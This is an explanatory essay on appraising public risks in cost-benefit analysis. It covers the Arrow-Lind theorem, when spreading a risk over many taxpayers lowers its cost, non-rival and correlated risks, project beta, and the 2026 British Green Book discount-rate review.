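# Appraising public risks that fall on everyone at once: when spreading a risk over more people reduces its cost, and when it does not

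## Why governments are often told to ignore risk

Cost-benefit analysis is the standard way governments appraise public projects. Officials list all the benefits and costs of a project, such as a dam, a vaccine stockpile or a new safety rule, put a money value on each, and compare the totals. Few of these values are certain in advance. A dam's yield depends on rainfall, and its cost depends on the rock engineers find when they dig. The appraiser therefore has to decide whether a project with an uncertain result should score lower than one with the same average result and no uncertainty.

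Private investors usually value a risky project less than a safe one with the same expected return. Since 1970, many economists have advised governments not to do this, arguing that a nation has so many taxpayers that each bears almost none of any one project's risk. The advice is sound when taxpayers divide a single gain or loss among themselves. It does not apply to a pandemic, a severe depression or human extinction, because exposing one more person does not reduce anyone else's risk.

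### What a risk costs the person who bears it

Suppose a person with an income of $50,000 faces a fair coin toss that adds $10,000 on heads and removes $10,000 on tails. The average outcome is still $50,000, yet most people would pay to avoid the toss. The extra $10,000 would buy less pressing things than the $10,000 they could lose, so the possible loss matters more than the possible gain. Economists call this attitude risk aversion. The OECD manual *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* cites the large demand for insurance as evidence of it.

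The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that a person values as much as the gamble. The risk premium, or cost of risk, is the gap between the gamble's average value and that sure amount. Both depend on how averse the person is to risk, which economists summarise in a coefficient of relative risk aversion. At a coefficient of 2, a one per cent rise in income lowers the worth of an extra dollar by about two per cent, and the coin toss has a certainty equivalent of $48,000 and a risk premium of $2,000. A coefficient of 2 is on the cautious side of the evidence the OECD reviews. Experiments tend to give about 1 and British insurance markets about 1.5, although people make some private decisions as if the figure were above 10.

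A short formula gives the premium for small risks:

risk premium ≈ ½ × a × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean, here $10,000 squared, or 100 million. Its square root, the standard deviation, is $10,000 and measures the typical size of the swing. The letter a is absolute risk aversion, which is relative risk aversion divided by income, or 2 / 50,000 = 0.00004. Half of 0.00004 times 100 million is $2,000 again.

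The cost of a risk falls faster than its size, because variance is proportional to the square of the stake. The whole case for ignoring risk in public projects rests on this. Cutting the stake in the coin toss from $10,000 to $5,000 lowers the premium from $2,000 to $500. Cutting it to $1,000, a tenth of the original stake, lowers the premium to $20, a hundredth of the original premium.

### Where risk enters an appraisal

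Public projects pay off over decades, so appraisers use a yearly discount rate to mark down future benefits and costs and compare them with present ones. Small differences in this rate matter a great deal. A benefit of $1 billion that arrives in thirty years is worth about $412 million today at 3 per cent and about $131 million at 7 per cent. American officials used these two rates for many years (Gollier 2025, *The Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta*). The 7 per cent rate represented the average pre-tax return on private capital. Part of that return compensates investors for bearing risk, and the economist William Nordhaus criticised the official guidance for missing this.

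An appraiser can account for risk by raising the discount rate, as a private investor would. The OECD sets out an alternative, which is to subtract the risk premium from each year's average benefit and discount the result, called the certainty equivalent, at the riskless rate. This is the rate on a loan with no chance of default. Used consistently, either method counts the project's risk once. If the premium is zero, the certainty equivalent equals the average benefit, so the appraiser discounts average benefits at the riskless rate.

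In this debate, to ignore risk means to value a project at its average benefit, without a further deduction for the spread of outcomes around that average. The average already accounts for the chance of failure. If a project would yield $100 million but has a 30 per cent chance of yielding nothing, its average benefit is $70 million, and a government that counts it as $100 million has made a plain mistake. The OECD treats calculating average values as the minimum for any appraisal of an uncertain project. The dispute is about whether to make the further deduction.

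### Pooling many projects and splitting one

Economists argued over that deduction through the 1960s and early 1970s. Deborah Lucas, who rejects the case for a riskless rate, describes the debate as "raging" among the leading figures of the time. In their 1970 paper *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions*, Arrow and Lind framed the question as whether a government should discount its investments the same way private investors do.

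Jack Hirshleifer thought that governments should take risk into account when appraising public investments. He argued that private industries earn different returns because they carry different risks, and that those differences should guide public investment too, a view that Sandmo (1974) compares with those of his opponents in *Discount Rates for Public Investment Under Uncertainty*. On Hirshleifer's view, a government that builds a power station should discount its returns at the rate investors demand from private power companies of similar riskiness.

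Paul Samuelson and William Vickrey replied that the government has far more projects, and more varied ones, than any private company. It can therefore pool many separate risks, so that good and bad outcomes offset one another. Ahsan and Tsigaris (2002), in *Measuring the Social Discount Rate under Uncertainty*, quote Samuelson's argument that General Motors could borrow more cheaply than the smaller American Motors because it pooled more independent risks, and that the nation as a whole, which he called "We, Inc.", was "a better pooler than even GM".

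Arrow and Lind also arrived at the riskless rate, but through risk spreading, in which many people each take a small share of one uncertain gain or loss. Readers have often confused this argument with the one based on risk pooling. Gollier himself presents a sentence from the 1970 paper about the government's superior ability to pool risks as the content of the theorem. But in a passage quoted by Gardner (1979) in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, Arrow and Lind wrote that the result holds "not because the government is able to pool investments". It holds because each investment's risk is divided among a great many taxpayers.

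Suppose a hundred people each face a separate coin toss for $10,000 and pool their risks by sharing the combined result equally. Heads and tails largely cancel, so the typical swing per person falls to $1,000 and the premium per person falls from $2,000 to $20. Now suppose ten people spread the risk of a single $10,000 toss by splitting it. Each again faces a swing of $1,000 and a premium of $20, but nothing cancels, so the group still gains or loses the full $10,000 and all ten gain or lose together. Pooling therefore requires many projects with largely unrelated outcomes, while spreading works even for a single dam if enough people split the risk.

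Hirshleifer's side answered both arguments. Sandmo wrote in 1972 that for almost any public investment, one can find a private industry whose returns move closely with it. That shared movement remains however many projects the government owns and however many taxpayers share the risk. Hirshleifer's side also warned that if the government lends itself money at the riskless rate while companies must earn more, cheap public capital displaces more valuable private investments.

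According to Ahsan and Tsigaris, Arrow and Lind conceded much of this warning for an economy with perfect capital markets. They added that a project there should be discounted at the riskless rate, whoever undertakes it, if its returns are unrelated to investors' other holdings. Their argument from spreading applies more widely because it does not assume perfect markets. Real households often cannot diversify fully, so it matters to them that the government can divide a risk into very small shares.

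### The Arrow-Lind theorem

Let a project have an uncertain net return with variance V, and let n identical taxpayers each receive or pay one n-th of it. Dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n squared, so each taxpayer holds a risk with variance V/n². The formula for the premium then gives:

- for each taxpayer, about aV/(2n²);
- for all n taxpayers together, n times as much, or about aV/(2n).

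Both go to zero as n grows. Fesselmeyer, Mirman and Santugini get the same expression for each person's premium in a model where taxpayers choose how much of the risk to bear.

Any fixed sum becomes tiny per person when enough people split it. A tax of $1 billion on 100 million people is only $10 a head, but the total is still $1 billion. With risk, the total cost also shrinks toward zero as more people share it. Doubling the number of taxpayers halves each person's stake and so quarters each person's premium, which halves the total. Gallagher and Snow rightly call this disappearance of the total the more decisive part of the argument. Cost-benefit analysis adds up what everyone would pay, so a large total matters even when each person's share is tiny.

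The cost of a risk grows with the square of the stake because an extra dollar matters more to people when they have less. With $10,000 at stake, the person at $50,000 would miss the lost dollars far more than they would enjoy the gained ones. With $10 at stake, there is almost no difference. At an absolute risk aversion of 0.00004, a dollar is worth only about 0.04 per cent more to someone who has just lost $10. People therefore treat such small gains and losses almost alike, and care almost entirely about the average outcome.

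Suppose a public project's return has a standard deviation of $1 billion, and each taxpayer earns $50,000 and has a relative risk aversion of 2.

| Number of taxpayers | Typical swing for each | Risk premium for each | Risk premium for all together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $200 million |
| 1 million | $1,000 | $20 | $20 million |
| 10 million | $100 | $0.20 | $2 million |
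| 100 million | $10 | $0.002 | $200,000 |

In the top row, each taxpayer faces the original coin toss. Adding rows for far fewer taxpayers would not be useful, because the formula holds only for risks that are small relative to income. With 10,000 taxpayers, the typical swing would be twice a person's income.

Whether a project is worth doing can depend on the number of taxpayers. Suppose its average net return is $10 million, which is small for a project that could easily gain or lose $1 billion. A city-state of 1 million taxpayers should reject it, because the cost of risk is $20 million and the project would leave its people $10 million worse off. In a country of 100 million taxpayers, the cost of risk falls to $200,000, so the country should accept the project and its average gain of $9.8 million. An appraiser there who ignored risk would be wrong by only two per cent.

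The formula with variances is an approximation. *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (Foldes and Rees, 1977) gives a short proof that avoids it and makes the assumptions explicit. Here x is a taxpayer's income without the project, r is that taxpayer's share of the return, u is the function that turns income into wellbeing, and E is the average over all possible outcomes.

1. The project makes the taxpayer better off if E[u(x + r) − u(x)] is above zero.
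2. The change in wellbeing equals the share r times the worth of an extra dollar, u′, at some income between x and x + r. The test becomes whether E[r × u′] is above zero.
3. Multiply by n, which cannot change the sign. As the population grows, r shrinks towards nothing, so u′ settles at its value without the project, u′(x). The product n × r settles at some fixed uncertain amount R. With identical taxpayers R is simply the project's whole return.
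4. The test is now whether E[R × u′(x)] is above zero. If R is independent of x, the average of the product is the product of the averages, E[R] × E[u′(x)].
5. An extra dollar always has some worth, so E[u′(x)] is positive, and only the sign of E[R] matters.

In a large enough population, then, each taxpayer gains from the project if and only if its average return is positive. The curvature of u, which represents risk aversion, no longer affects the result.

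Foldes and Rees pointed out that if the theorem applied generally, governments could discount average returns at a riskless rate, which would justify more public investment than market rates allow. Governments would also have a reason to buy into private ventures wherever state participation spread the risk over more people. Lucas calls the proposition radical. Baumstark and Gollier, in *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, credit the theorem with a crucial role in the evaluation of public policies around the world. Most governments still apply one discount rate to all projects, however risky, and Gollier reports that people long thought the theorem justified this. The theorem does not justify this practice in general, because Arrow and Lind attached three conditions to it.

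### The three conditions

**The government takes all the returns and distributes them through taxes.** Arrow and Lind assumed that the government collects every benefit of the project, pays every cost, and passes on the balance by raising or lowering taxes. This assumption brings the taxpayer's share r into the proof, because the project affects each person only through a small change in their tax bill. Arrow and Lind knew the assumption was strong. An irrigation scheme, for example, benefits particular farmers, and the government never receives what they keep. Ahsan and Tsigaris report that Arrow and Lind wanted appraisers to follow the recipients' own attitudes to time and risk for such private gains, and to use the riskless rate only for the government's portion.

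**The returns are independent of people's other income.** Independence means that knowing how the economy has done would not help anyone predict how the project has done. Step 4 of the proof depends on this condition. The OECD divides the cost of risk into two components, one for the project's own variance and one for its tendency to move with national income. Spreading reduces the first, while the independence condition assumes the second is zero. A project that rises and falls with the economy therefore needs a separate price for that risk. In a sentence that Gollier quotes, Arrow and Lind made their conclusions conditional on "returns from a public investment being independent of other components of national income". They left open what happens when returns and income are positively correlated. In a passage that Ahsan and Tsigaris cite, they wrote that the question was then "whether this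 correlation is so high as to invalidate the previous result". Answering it requires measuring the correlation, and the 1970 paper gave no method for doing so.

**Each person's share tends to zero as the population grows.** Arrow and Lind gave their formal proof for taxpayers with the same preferences, the same tax rates and incomes drawn from the same distribution, but maintained that the result holds without this uniformity. Foldes and Rees quote the proviso that each individual's share must become "arbitrarily smaller" as the number of taxpayers grows. In the worked example, each share shrinks because the project's swing is assumed to stay at $1 billion whether one million or a hundred million people bear it.

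## Test whether the risk shrinks as more people share it

The third condition is the easiest to check, so an appraiser should begin there by asking whether each person's possible loss would halve if the exposed population doubled. The answer is enough to decide most cases. If the loss would halve, people can spread the risk, and its total cost shrinks as the population grows. If each person's loss would stay the same, it is a shared risk, and its total cost grows with the population.

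Suppose a dam might run $1 billion over budget. The overrun would cost $20 each if 50 million taxpayers shared it, and $10 each if 100 million did. But if a pandemic would cost each person $1,000 in lost earnings, doubling the population would not reduce that amount, because the additional people would lose earnings too. The test is about how much each person would lose if the bad outcome happened. The chance of that outcome may be the same for the dam and the pandemic.

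The appraiser should test each benefit and cost separately, since one project can contain both kinds of risk. If a nuclear power station runs over budget, each taxpayer bears less of the extra cost when more taxpayers share it, but having more people downwind of a radiation leak does not reduce anyone's exposure.

### Three cases in which each share stays large

Foldes and Rees listed three cases in which a person's share of a project does not become negligible as the population grows. The first is public goods, which people can enjoy without using them up. A lighthouse guides a hundred ships as well as it guides one. Economists call such benefits non-rival, and harms can be non-rival too. A poisoned atmosphere is just as harmful to each person when more people breathe it. The Arrow-Lind proof requires that each person's share, multiplied by the number of people, approach a fixed amount as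 the population grows. When a benefit or harm is non-rival, each share stays the same, so the product grows without limit and the proof fails.

For a non-rival loss with variance v per person, each person's premium is av/2 regardless of how many people share the risk, so the total for n people is nav/2. If the standard deviation is $1,000 per person and absolute risk aversion (a) is 0.00004, each premium is $20. The total is $20 million for 1 million people and $2 billion for 100 million. The divided $1 billion risk in the previous section also costs $20 million in total when 1 million people share it. When 100 million people share each risk, the non-rival one costs 10,000 times as much as the divided one.

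Foldes and Rees also excluded projects whose scale must grow with the population, such as a national electricity grid. A country with twice as many people needs roughly twice the grid. If construction might cost $1,000 a head more or less than planned in the smaller country, the same is true in the larger one, so each person's premium stays at $20 even though more people share the risk.

The remaining case is an effect that falls on a small group. Suppose an irrigation scheme serves 1,000 farmers and its return to them has a standard deviation of $10 million, or $10,000 each. Each farmer's premium is $2,000 and the total is $2 million, whether the country has one million people or a hundred million. Foldes and Rees applied this exception both to projects designed for a minority and to any project's side effects that unavoidably fall on particular groups.

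A government can spread the farmers' risk by taxing their gains and compensating their losses. Among 100 million taxpayers, the same swing is ten cents each, and the total cost of risk falls from $2 million to $20. Compensation cannot spread a non-rival loss that strikes the whole country, because nobody is outside the exposed group to pay for it.

The table compares these cases with two more: projects that are partly non-rival, and separate losses that people pool.

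| Risk | Example | Each person's possible loss if the population doubles | Total cost of risk if the population doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum split through taxes | Overrun on one dam | Halves | Halves |
| Non-rival harm | Poisoned atmosphere | Stays the same | Doubles |
| Project scaled to the population | Electricity grid | Stays the same | Doubles |
| Effect on a small group, without compensation | Irrigation returns to 1,000 farmers | Stays the same for the group | Stays the same |
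| Partly non-rival effect | Reservoir that supplies water and alters a landscape | Falls towards the non-rival part | Doubles, once the population is large |
| Unrelated losses, pooled | House fires | Typical swing falls by about 30 per cent | Stays the same |
| Related losses, pooled | Harvests in one drought region | Falls towards a floor | Doubles, once the population is large |

### Environmental harms and mixed projects

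Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Externalities and the Arrow-Lind Public Investment Theorem* (1973) extends the Arrow-Lind set-up to public investments with uncertain environmental side effects, according to Hochrainer and Pflug's *Natural Disaster Risk Bearing Ability of Governments* (2009). An externality is an effect on people who have no part in the decision that causes it, such as smoke from a power station. Such environmental effects do not meet the theorem's first condition. Each taxpayer receives a small part of the power station's profit or loss, but having more people downwind does not reduce the smoke each one breathes.

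However, not every environmental effect is wholly non-rival. Mäler and Fisher note in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values* that a person's benefit does not depend on population size only when the good is a pure public good without congestion. A crowded park gives each visitor less, but a person's benefit may rise with the population if users help one another. Harms can also grow with the population. An infectious disease may spread faster where people live more densely, so doubling the number of people could increase each person's expected loss, whereas an ordinary shared risk would leave it unchanged.

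In a later paper, *Energy and Environment in the Long Term*, Fisher (1988) still counted pooling and spreading among the reasons for a public discount rate below the market rate. He argued that a low rate need not favour projects that damage the environment, provided that appraisers count the environmental costs correctly. A low rate gives more weight to both distant damage and distant benefits.

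Gallagher and Snow modelled projects whose benefits are partly divisible and partly non-rival, varying the fraction that people must divide among themselves. The Arrow-Lind theorem holds when this fraction is 1, but when it is 0 the total cost of the risk stays positive however large the economy becomes.

Suppose the divisible fraction is 0.9, and a person who received the whole benefit would face a standard deviation of $1,000. In a large population, each person's risk from the divisible part is almost zero, but the non-rival tenth still leaves each person with a standard deviation of $100. Each person's premium is then $0.20, which adds up to $200,000 for 1 million people and $20 million for 100 million. This is a hundredth of the cost of a wholly non-rival risk, but it still grows with the population. Appraisers should therefore look for the non-rival part of a project even when it is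 small.

Gallagher and Snow confirmed that, under some assumptions about preferences, the cost of risk falls steadily as a project becomes more divisible. They also found that the cost can rise if people become much less averse to risk as they grow richer. A more divisible project gives each person a benefit that varies less but is also smaller on average. This leaves people poorer than a non-rival benefit would, and if lower income makes them much more cautious, their risk premium can rise. The exception matters only for projects large enough to change people's incomes noticeably.

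### Separate losses that move together

Many losses fall on people individually but are still related. Each farmer has a separate harvest, but one drought can ruin thousands of harvests in the same year. Correlation measures how closely two outcomes move together. It is 0 when they show no tendency to rise and fall together, and 1 when they move together perfectly.

Suppose n people each face a loss with variance v, every pair of losses has correlation c, and the group pools the losses and shares them equally. The variance of the combined loss has two sources. Each of the n losses adds v, and the links between them add cv for each of n(n − 1) pairings, counting each pair in both directions. Each person pays one n-th of the combined loss, so its variance must be divided by n squared:

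variance per person = v × [(1 − c)/n + c]

The first term in the brackets disappears as the group grows. The second stays, so the variance never falls below cv. With a standard deviation of $1,000 per person and the same risk aversion as before, the premiums are:

| Correlation | Premium each among 100 people | Premium each among 1 million | Total for 1 million | Total for 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
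| 0 | $0.20 | $0.00002 | $20 | $20 |
| 0.01 | $0.40 | $0.20 | $200,000 | $20 million |
| 0.1 | $2.18 | $2 | $2 million | $200 million |
| 1 | $20 | $20 | $20 million | $2 billion |

At a correlation of 0.1, pooling among a hundred people lowers each person's premium from $20 to $2.18, and expanding the pool to a million lowers it by only another 18 cents. Even a correlation of 0.01, which an appraiser could easily overlook, raises the total premium for 100 million people to $20 million, from $20 with no correlation.

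Adding people to the pool reduces each person's risk only to a certain level. *Financial Markets for Unknown Risks* (1998) explains why by separating uncertainty about how many people will fall ill from uncertainty about who will, for any given number. Pooling deals with uncertainty about who falls ill, because the healthy pay the sick, but everyone's contribution still rises when more people fall ill.

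People have long managed the part of a risk that pooling can remove. *Global Environmental Risks* (Chichilnisky and Heal, 1993) gives the example of peasant farmers in medieval England, who each held many scattered parcels of land that droughts, floods and frosts would affect differently. This method works when bad weather is local. The paper notes that climate change differs from the risks farmers have managed for centuries partly because it is global.

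A similar floor appears when people share a single project whose return moves with their incomes, the case that Arrow and Lind left open. In *On the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, Magill (1984) proved that as each share shrinks, only the risk from this dependence on incomes remains. He compared a nation that adds taxpayers to an investor who buys many different assets and so escapes the risks peculiar to each asset, but not the risk common to them all. A project can therefore pass the population test and still carry a cost of risk.

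### Spreading the cost of prevention

When a loss falls on everyone at once, the loss per person does not shrink as the population grows, but the cost per person of preventing it often does. Suppose a $1 billion programme would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance that everyone loses $10,000. The expected loss is $10 per person, whatever the population. In a country of 1 million people, the programme costs $1,000 per person, a hundred times the expected loss, so the country should reject it. In a country of 100 million, it costs $10 per person, which equals the expected loss.

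The programme also removes risk, and by the short formula each person would pay a premium of about $2 to avoid it. That brings the total each would pay for the protection to about $12, so the programme breaks even at about 83 million people. The case for prevention therefore gets stronger as the exposed population grows. Ten countries of 10 million people would each reject the programme at $100 a head, but would gain by paying for it together at $10 a head.

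Uncertainty about the programme's own cost matters less as more taxpayers share it, as Arrow and Lind described. If the $1 billion cost has a standard deviation of $500 million, the share paid by each of 100 million taxpayers has a standard deviation of $5, and the total cost of that risk is only $50,000. An appraiser who ignores risk in both the costs and the benefits therefore gets the cost almost right but undervalues the protection by $200 million.

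This advantage depends on a cost that does not grow with the population. Research on a vaccine costs the same whether it protects one million people or a hundred million. The total cost of doses rises with the population because each extra person needs one, so the cost of doses per head stays roughly level, as it does for the electricity grid.

### Why small states cannot spread large disasters

Dividing a loss among taxpayers helps only if each share is small compared with income. Hochrainer and Pflug contrast the 2002 floods in Germany with Hurricane Mitch in Honduras. The floods caused direct losses of about €9.2 billion, and the German government raised more money than it needed to finance them, mainly through taxation. Mitch caused about $2 billion of direct damage, but only 6.2 million people could share it, and more than half of them lived below the poverty line. An equal split would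 have cost each person about $320, and Hochrainer and Pflug judge that extra taxation on that scale was not feasible.

The Honduran loss technically passes the population test, since twice as many taxpayers would each have owed half as much. But the country had too few taxpayers, with too little income, for spreading the loss to help. Small and poor states also often own only a few large pieces of infrastructure, so they have little to pool, and a single storm or earthquake can hit much of the country at once.

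Magill gives an extreme example where a project is people's only source of income. Suppose an island lives entirely on one mine, which is equally likely to yield $150 million or $50 million. For people with a relative risk aversion of 1, the certainty equivalent is about $87 million, so risk costs them about $13 million of the $100 million average. Doubling the population halves each person's potential gain or loss, but it also halves their income, so the total cost of risk stays at $13 million. The appraiser should therefore check that, as more people share the risk, each person's share of the loss shrinks relative to what they have to live on.

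Hochrainer and Pflug argue that a dollar of disaster damage to infrastructure does more harm than an extra dollar of investment does good, even when the sums are small. A government building roads chooses the most useful ones its budget allows, so the last dollar it spends adds relatively little traffic. A disaster destroys roads regardless of how useful they are, and one broken link can make several others useless. In their model network of twelve links, random damage reduces traffic by more than a planned budget cut of the same value would.

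This changes the effect of spreading a risk, because the cost of the risk becomes proportional to the stake instead of to its square. Suppose people give a lost dollar one and a half times the weight of a gained one, and otherwise care only about averages. A coin toss for $1,000 then has a risk premium of about $167. If ten people split it, each person's premium is about $16.70, and the total is still $167. In their main result, Hochrainer and Pflug prove that the total premium stays above zero however finely people divide such a risk, unless the yearly repair budget covers the worst possible disaster. They chose the costs in their road network for illustration, so the example gives a reason to expect the effect but does not measure its size in any real country.

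A small state can sometimes make a loss manageable by sharing it with outsiders. The damage that overwhelmed Honduras would have cost about $2 per person if a billion people had shared it. This doesn't work for a global catastrophe, because there are no outsiders to share the loss.

### Small chances and large populations

Spreading a public risk over more people lowers its cost by making each person's possible loss small, as in the situation Arrow and Lind described. Giving each person a small chance of a large loss does not have this effect. Appraisers sometimes dismiss a risk because each citizen bears only a tiny part of it, which could describe either case. For example, a 1-in-10 chance of losing $100 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10,000 both have an expected loss of $10, but the risk premium is less than 2 cents for the first and about $2 for the second.

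Another mistake is to count the people exposed without asking whether their losses are related. Suppose 100 million people each face that 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10,000 in a year. If the losses are independent, about 100,000 people lose money each year, and the national total stays close to $1 billion, typically within about $3 million. An insurer could cover everyone for little more than $10 a head. If a single cause produces all the losses, the total is zero in 999 years out of 1,000 on average and $1 trillion in the other. Each person's odds and possible loss are the same in both cases, so the appraiser has to find out whether one event could hit most of the population at once.

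## Price a risk that rises and falls with the whole economy

Bridge tolls pass the population test, but toll revenue falls short mostly in recessions, when losing a dollar hurts most. It therefore violates the Arrow-Lind condition that a project's returns be independent of the rest of the economy. The appraiser has to measure how closely the project's returns follow the economy and include the cost of that risk in the appraisal.

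### The cost that spreading leaves behind

Covariance measures how far two uncertain quantities move together. It equals their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. Suppose a taxpayer already has an uncertain income x and now receives one n-th of a project with return B. The variance of the taxpayer's total income becomes:

Var(x) + 2 Cov(B, x)/n + Var(B)/n²

The first term was there before the project. Half of absolute risk aversion (a) times the other two terms gives the premium that the project adds:

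- for each taxpayer, a × Cov(B, x)/n + a × Var(B)/(2n²);
- for all n taxpayers together, a × Cov(B, x) + a × Var(B)/(2n).

As n grows, the Var(B) term goes to zero, which is the Arrow-Lind result. The covariance term does not contain n, so it stays the same however many taxpayers there are. If incomes differ, x stands for income per head. One person's bad luck, such as losing a job during a boom, averages out across the population, and only the swings that people share affect the total.

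The earlier project has an average gain of $10 million and a standard deviation of $1 billion. In a country of 100 million taxpayers, its own variance costs only $200,000. This example assumes that income per head has a standard deviation of $1,500, which is 3 per cent of $50,000, and that a remains 0.00004.

| Correlation with income per head | Cost of moving with income | Value of the project after all costs of risk |
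|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −$30 million | $39.8 million |
| 0 | $0 | $9.8 million |
| 0.16 | $9.6 million | $0.2 million |
| 0.5 | $30 million | −$20.2 million |
| 1 | $60 million | −$50.2 million |

A correlation of 0.16 cancels almost all of the gain. At a correlation of 0.5, the project's risk costs each taxpayer 30 cents. Doubling the number of taxpayers would cut that to 15 cents each, but the total would still be $30 million.

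Baumstark and Gollier therefore accept the theorem for projects whose benefits have no link to total consumption, but reject it as a reason to discount every project at the riskless rate. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, Freeman and Groom (2026) also found the theorem hard to support on current evidence. They quote Lucas's judgement that the assumption of no economy-wide risk is "clearly violated for many if not most" government investments. One respondent to their survey disagreed, writing, "HM Treasury clearly does not believe in Arrow-Lind, I do." Freeman and Groom treat this as an empirical question that depends on how closely public benefits follow consumption.

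### Beta and the discount rate

Appraisers rarely know a covariance in dollars, so they use beta, the percentage by which a project's net benefits change when total consumption changes by 1 per cent. If a freight railway's net benefits are 3 per cent above forecast whenever consumption is 2 per cent above forecast, its beta is 1.5. A project whose net benefits are unrelated to the economy has a beta of zero.

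Beta turns the covariance into an addition to the discount rate:

discount rate = risk-free rate + beta × risk premium

Here the risk premium is the extra yearly return that society should require from a project with a beta of 1. In the standard model, it equals relative risk aversion times the variance of consumption growth. A project's benefit changes by beta per cent when consumption changes by 1 per cent, so its covariance with consumption growth, as a share of the average benefit, is beta times the variance of growth. Multiplying that covariance by relative risk aversion gives the extra return required from the project.

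Fixed costs raise the beta of a project's net benefit. Suppose a hospital building provides services worth £100 million a year with a beta of 0.5, and the government pays a private partner a fixed £60 million a year for it. If consumption falls by 2 per cent, the value of the services falls by £1 million. The net benefit then falls from £40 million to £39 million, or by 2.5 per cent, which gives a beta of 1.25. Freeman and Groom compare such contracts to company borrowing, and say that in principle the public sector should discount the net benefit at a higher rate.

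The formula gives a small premium if consumption varies only as much as it does in ordinary years. In Britain the standard deviation of yearly consumption growth is about 2.8 per cent. With a relative risk aversion of 1.25, the premium for a beta of 1 is 1.25 × 0.028², or about 0.1 per cent a year. Yet investors expect British shares to return about 5 per cent a year more than safe government bonds. Public appraisers can almost ignore beta if the formula's premium is correct, but beta matters a great deal if the premium on shares is the right measure.

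Part of the gap may come from rare disasters, such as wars and depressions, that ordinary years do not reveal. Let each year carry a 1 per cent chance that consumption falls by 30 per cent. After such a fall an extra pound is worth about 1.56 times as much as before, at the same risk aversion. This has two effects:

- A safe pound next year becomes more valuable, because it might arrive in the disaster. The risk-free rate falls by about 0.56 percentage points (0.01 × 0.56).
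- A project with a beta of 1 loses 30 per cent of its benefit just when a pound is worth most. Its premium rises by about 0.17 points (0.01 × 0.56 × 0.30), to roughly 0.27 per cent.

Freeman and Groom get a premium of 0.3 to 0.5 per cent when they add disasters to the standard model. That is several times the ordinary premium, though far below what shareholders earn. The result depends heavily on the assumed frequency and depth of disasters, and two centuries of data from one country provide little evidence about either.

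### Projects that pay most in bad times

In a simple example, income per head will be either $60,000 or $40,000, with equal chance. One project pays $100 only if income is high, and another pays $100 only if income is low. Both have an average benefit of $50.

With a relative risk aversion of 2, an extra dollar is worth 2.25 times as much at $40,000 as at $60,000. The project that pays in good times has a certainty equivalent of about $31, and the one that pays in bad times about $69. A government should refuse to pay $40 for the first but be willing to pay $60 for the second, even though it expects to get back only $50. Households do the same when they pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back in claims.

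The second project has a negative beta, meaning its benefit rises when consumption falls. Its risk premium is therefore negative, and its discount rate is below the risk-free rate. Pandemic preparedness is the usual example of such a social insurance project. The project's risk does not lower its value, because changes in its benefit offset changes in the value of everything else people own.

A project may reduce harm without having a negative beta. Routine road repairs prevent accidents, but they prevent more of them when the economy is strong and traffic is heavy. To judge the sign of beta, the appraiser should ask whether the project's benefits are larger when the economy is strong or when it is weak.

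### The British review of 2026

The Green Book is HM Treasury's guidance on appraisal. As of February 2026, the Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* set the standard discount rate at 3.5 per cent after inflation. Freeman and Groom re-estimated the rate from its components and recommended 3 per cent.

| Part of the rate | Old value | Recommended value |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for benefits now over later | 0.5% | 0.5% |
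| Allowance for people being richer later | 1 × 2% = 2% | 1.25 × 1.5% = 1.875% |
| Rare disasters | None | −0.5% |
| Risk-free rate | 2.5% | 1.875%, set at 2% |
| The "L" term | 1%, for catastrophic risk | 1%, as a risk premium |
| Standard rate | 3.5% | 3% |

The second row multiplies expected growth in consumption per head by the rate at which an extra pound becomes less valuable as people get richer. The reviewers cut expected growth because the old figure covered 1949 to 1999. They settled on a risk-free rate of 2 per cent after comparing their sum with other evidence. Index-linked government bonds, for example, yielded between 1.7 and 2.2 per cent above inflation in June 2026.

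The 1 per cent premium is more of a judgement, and could plausibly be half as large or nearly twice as large. The welfare model with disasters supports about 0.5 per cent, while market evidence supports 1.9 per cent. The market figure reflects that British shares earn about 5 per cent more than safe bonds, that the average public project has a beta of 0.4 to 0.5, and that the government faces fewer taxes and other frictions than private investors. Freeman and Groom also asked for opinions. The median answer was 0.85 per cent among 60 respondents outside government and 0.01 per cent among eight in government, although the reviewers suspect that some people who typed 0.01 meant 1 per cent.

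The accuracy of the market figure depends on how well companies represent public projects. Hospital, education and utility companies in Western Europe have betas below 0.6 once the effect of their debt is removed, and two listed funds that own British schools and hospitals have betas of 0.50 to 0.55. These betas are based on returns to owners, and a patient's benefit from treatment may follow the economy much less closely than a hospital company's profit does. If so, the market evidence overstates the premium for health projects.

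For social insurance projects, Freeman and Groom recommended a discount rate of 1.5 per cent, the sum of the same 2 per cent risk-free rate and a premium of −0.5 per cent. They define these projects as interventions that protect against severe risks to the whole of society and have their highest returns during acute economic decline. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and defences against the largest terrorist attacks. A department would need the Treasury's consent to use the rate.

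The review uses the figure of −0.5 per cent twice, with different meanings. The rare-disaster adjustment lowers the risk-free rate for every project, because any saving is worth more when a disaster is possible. The social insurance premium replaces the usual 1 per cent only for projects whose benefits are greatest in the disaster itself.

The choice of rate can decide whether a project goes ahead. Suppose a project has an average benefit of £100 million, due in 20 years.

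| Rate | Where it applies | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | Standard projects, old rule | £50.3 million |
| 3% | Standard projects, recommended | £55.4 million |
| 2% | No link to the economy | £67.3 million |
| 1.5% | Social insurance projects, recommended | £74.2 million |

If the project costs £60 million today, it passes appraisal only if it is classed as a social insurance project rather than a standard one. Reclassifying it adds £18.9 million to its value, nearly four times as much as the cut in the standard rate from 3.5 to 3 per cent does.

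The reviewers also recommended lower rates for later years. The standard rate would be 2.5 per cent for years 31 to 75 and 2.25 per cent for years 76 to 125, and the social insurance rate would be 1 per cent and then 0.75 per cent over the same periods. Each rate applies only to the years in its own band, so a benefit due in 50 years is discounted at the initial rate for 30 years and at the next rate for 20. A £100 million benefit due then is worth about £25 million today at the standard rates and £52 million at the social insurance rates. The rates decline because growth might settle at a lower level, a possibility the reviewers tested on British consumption data from 1830 to 2025.

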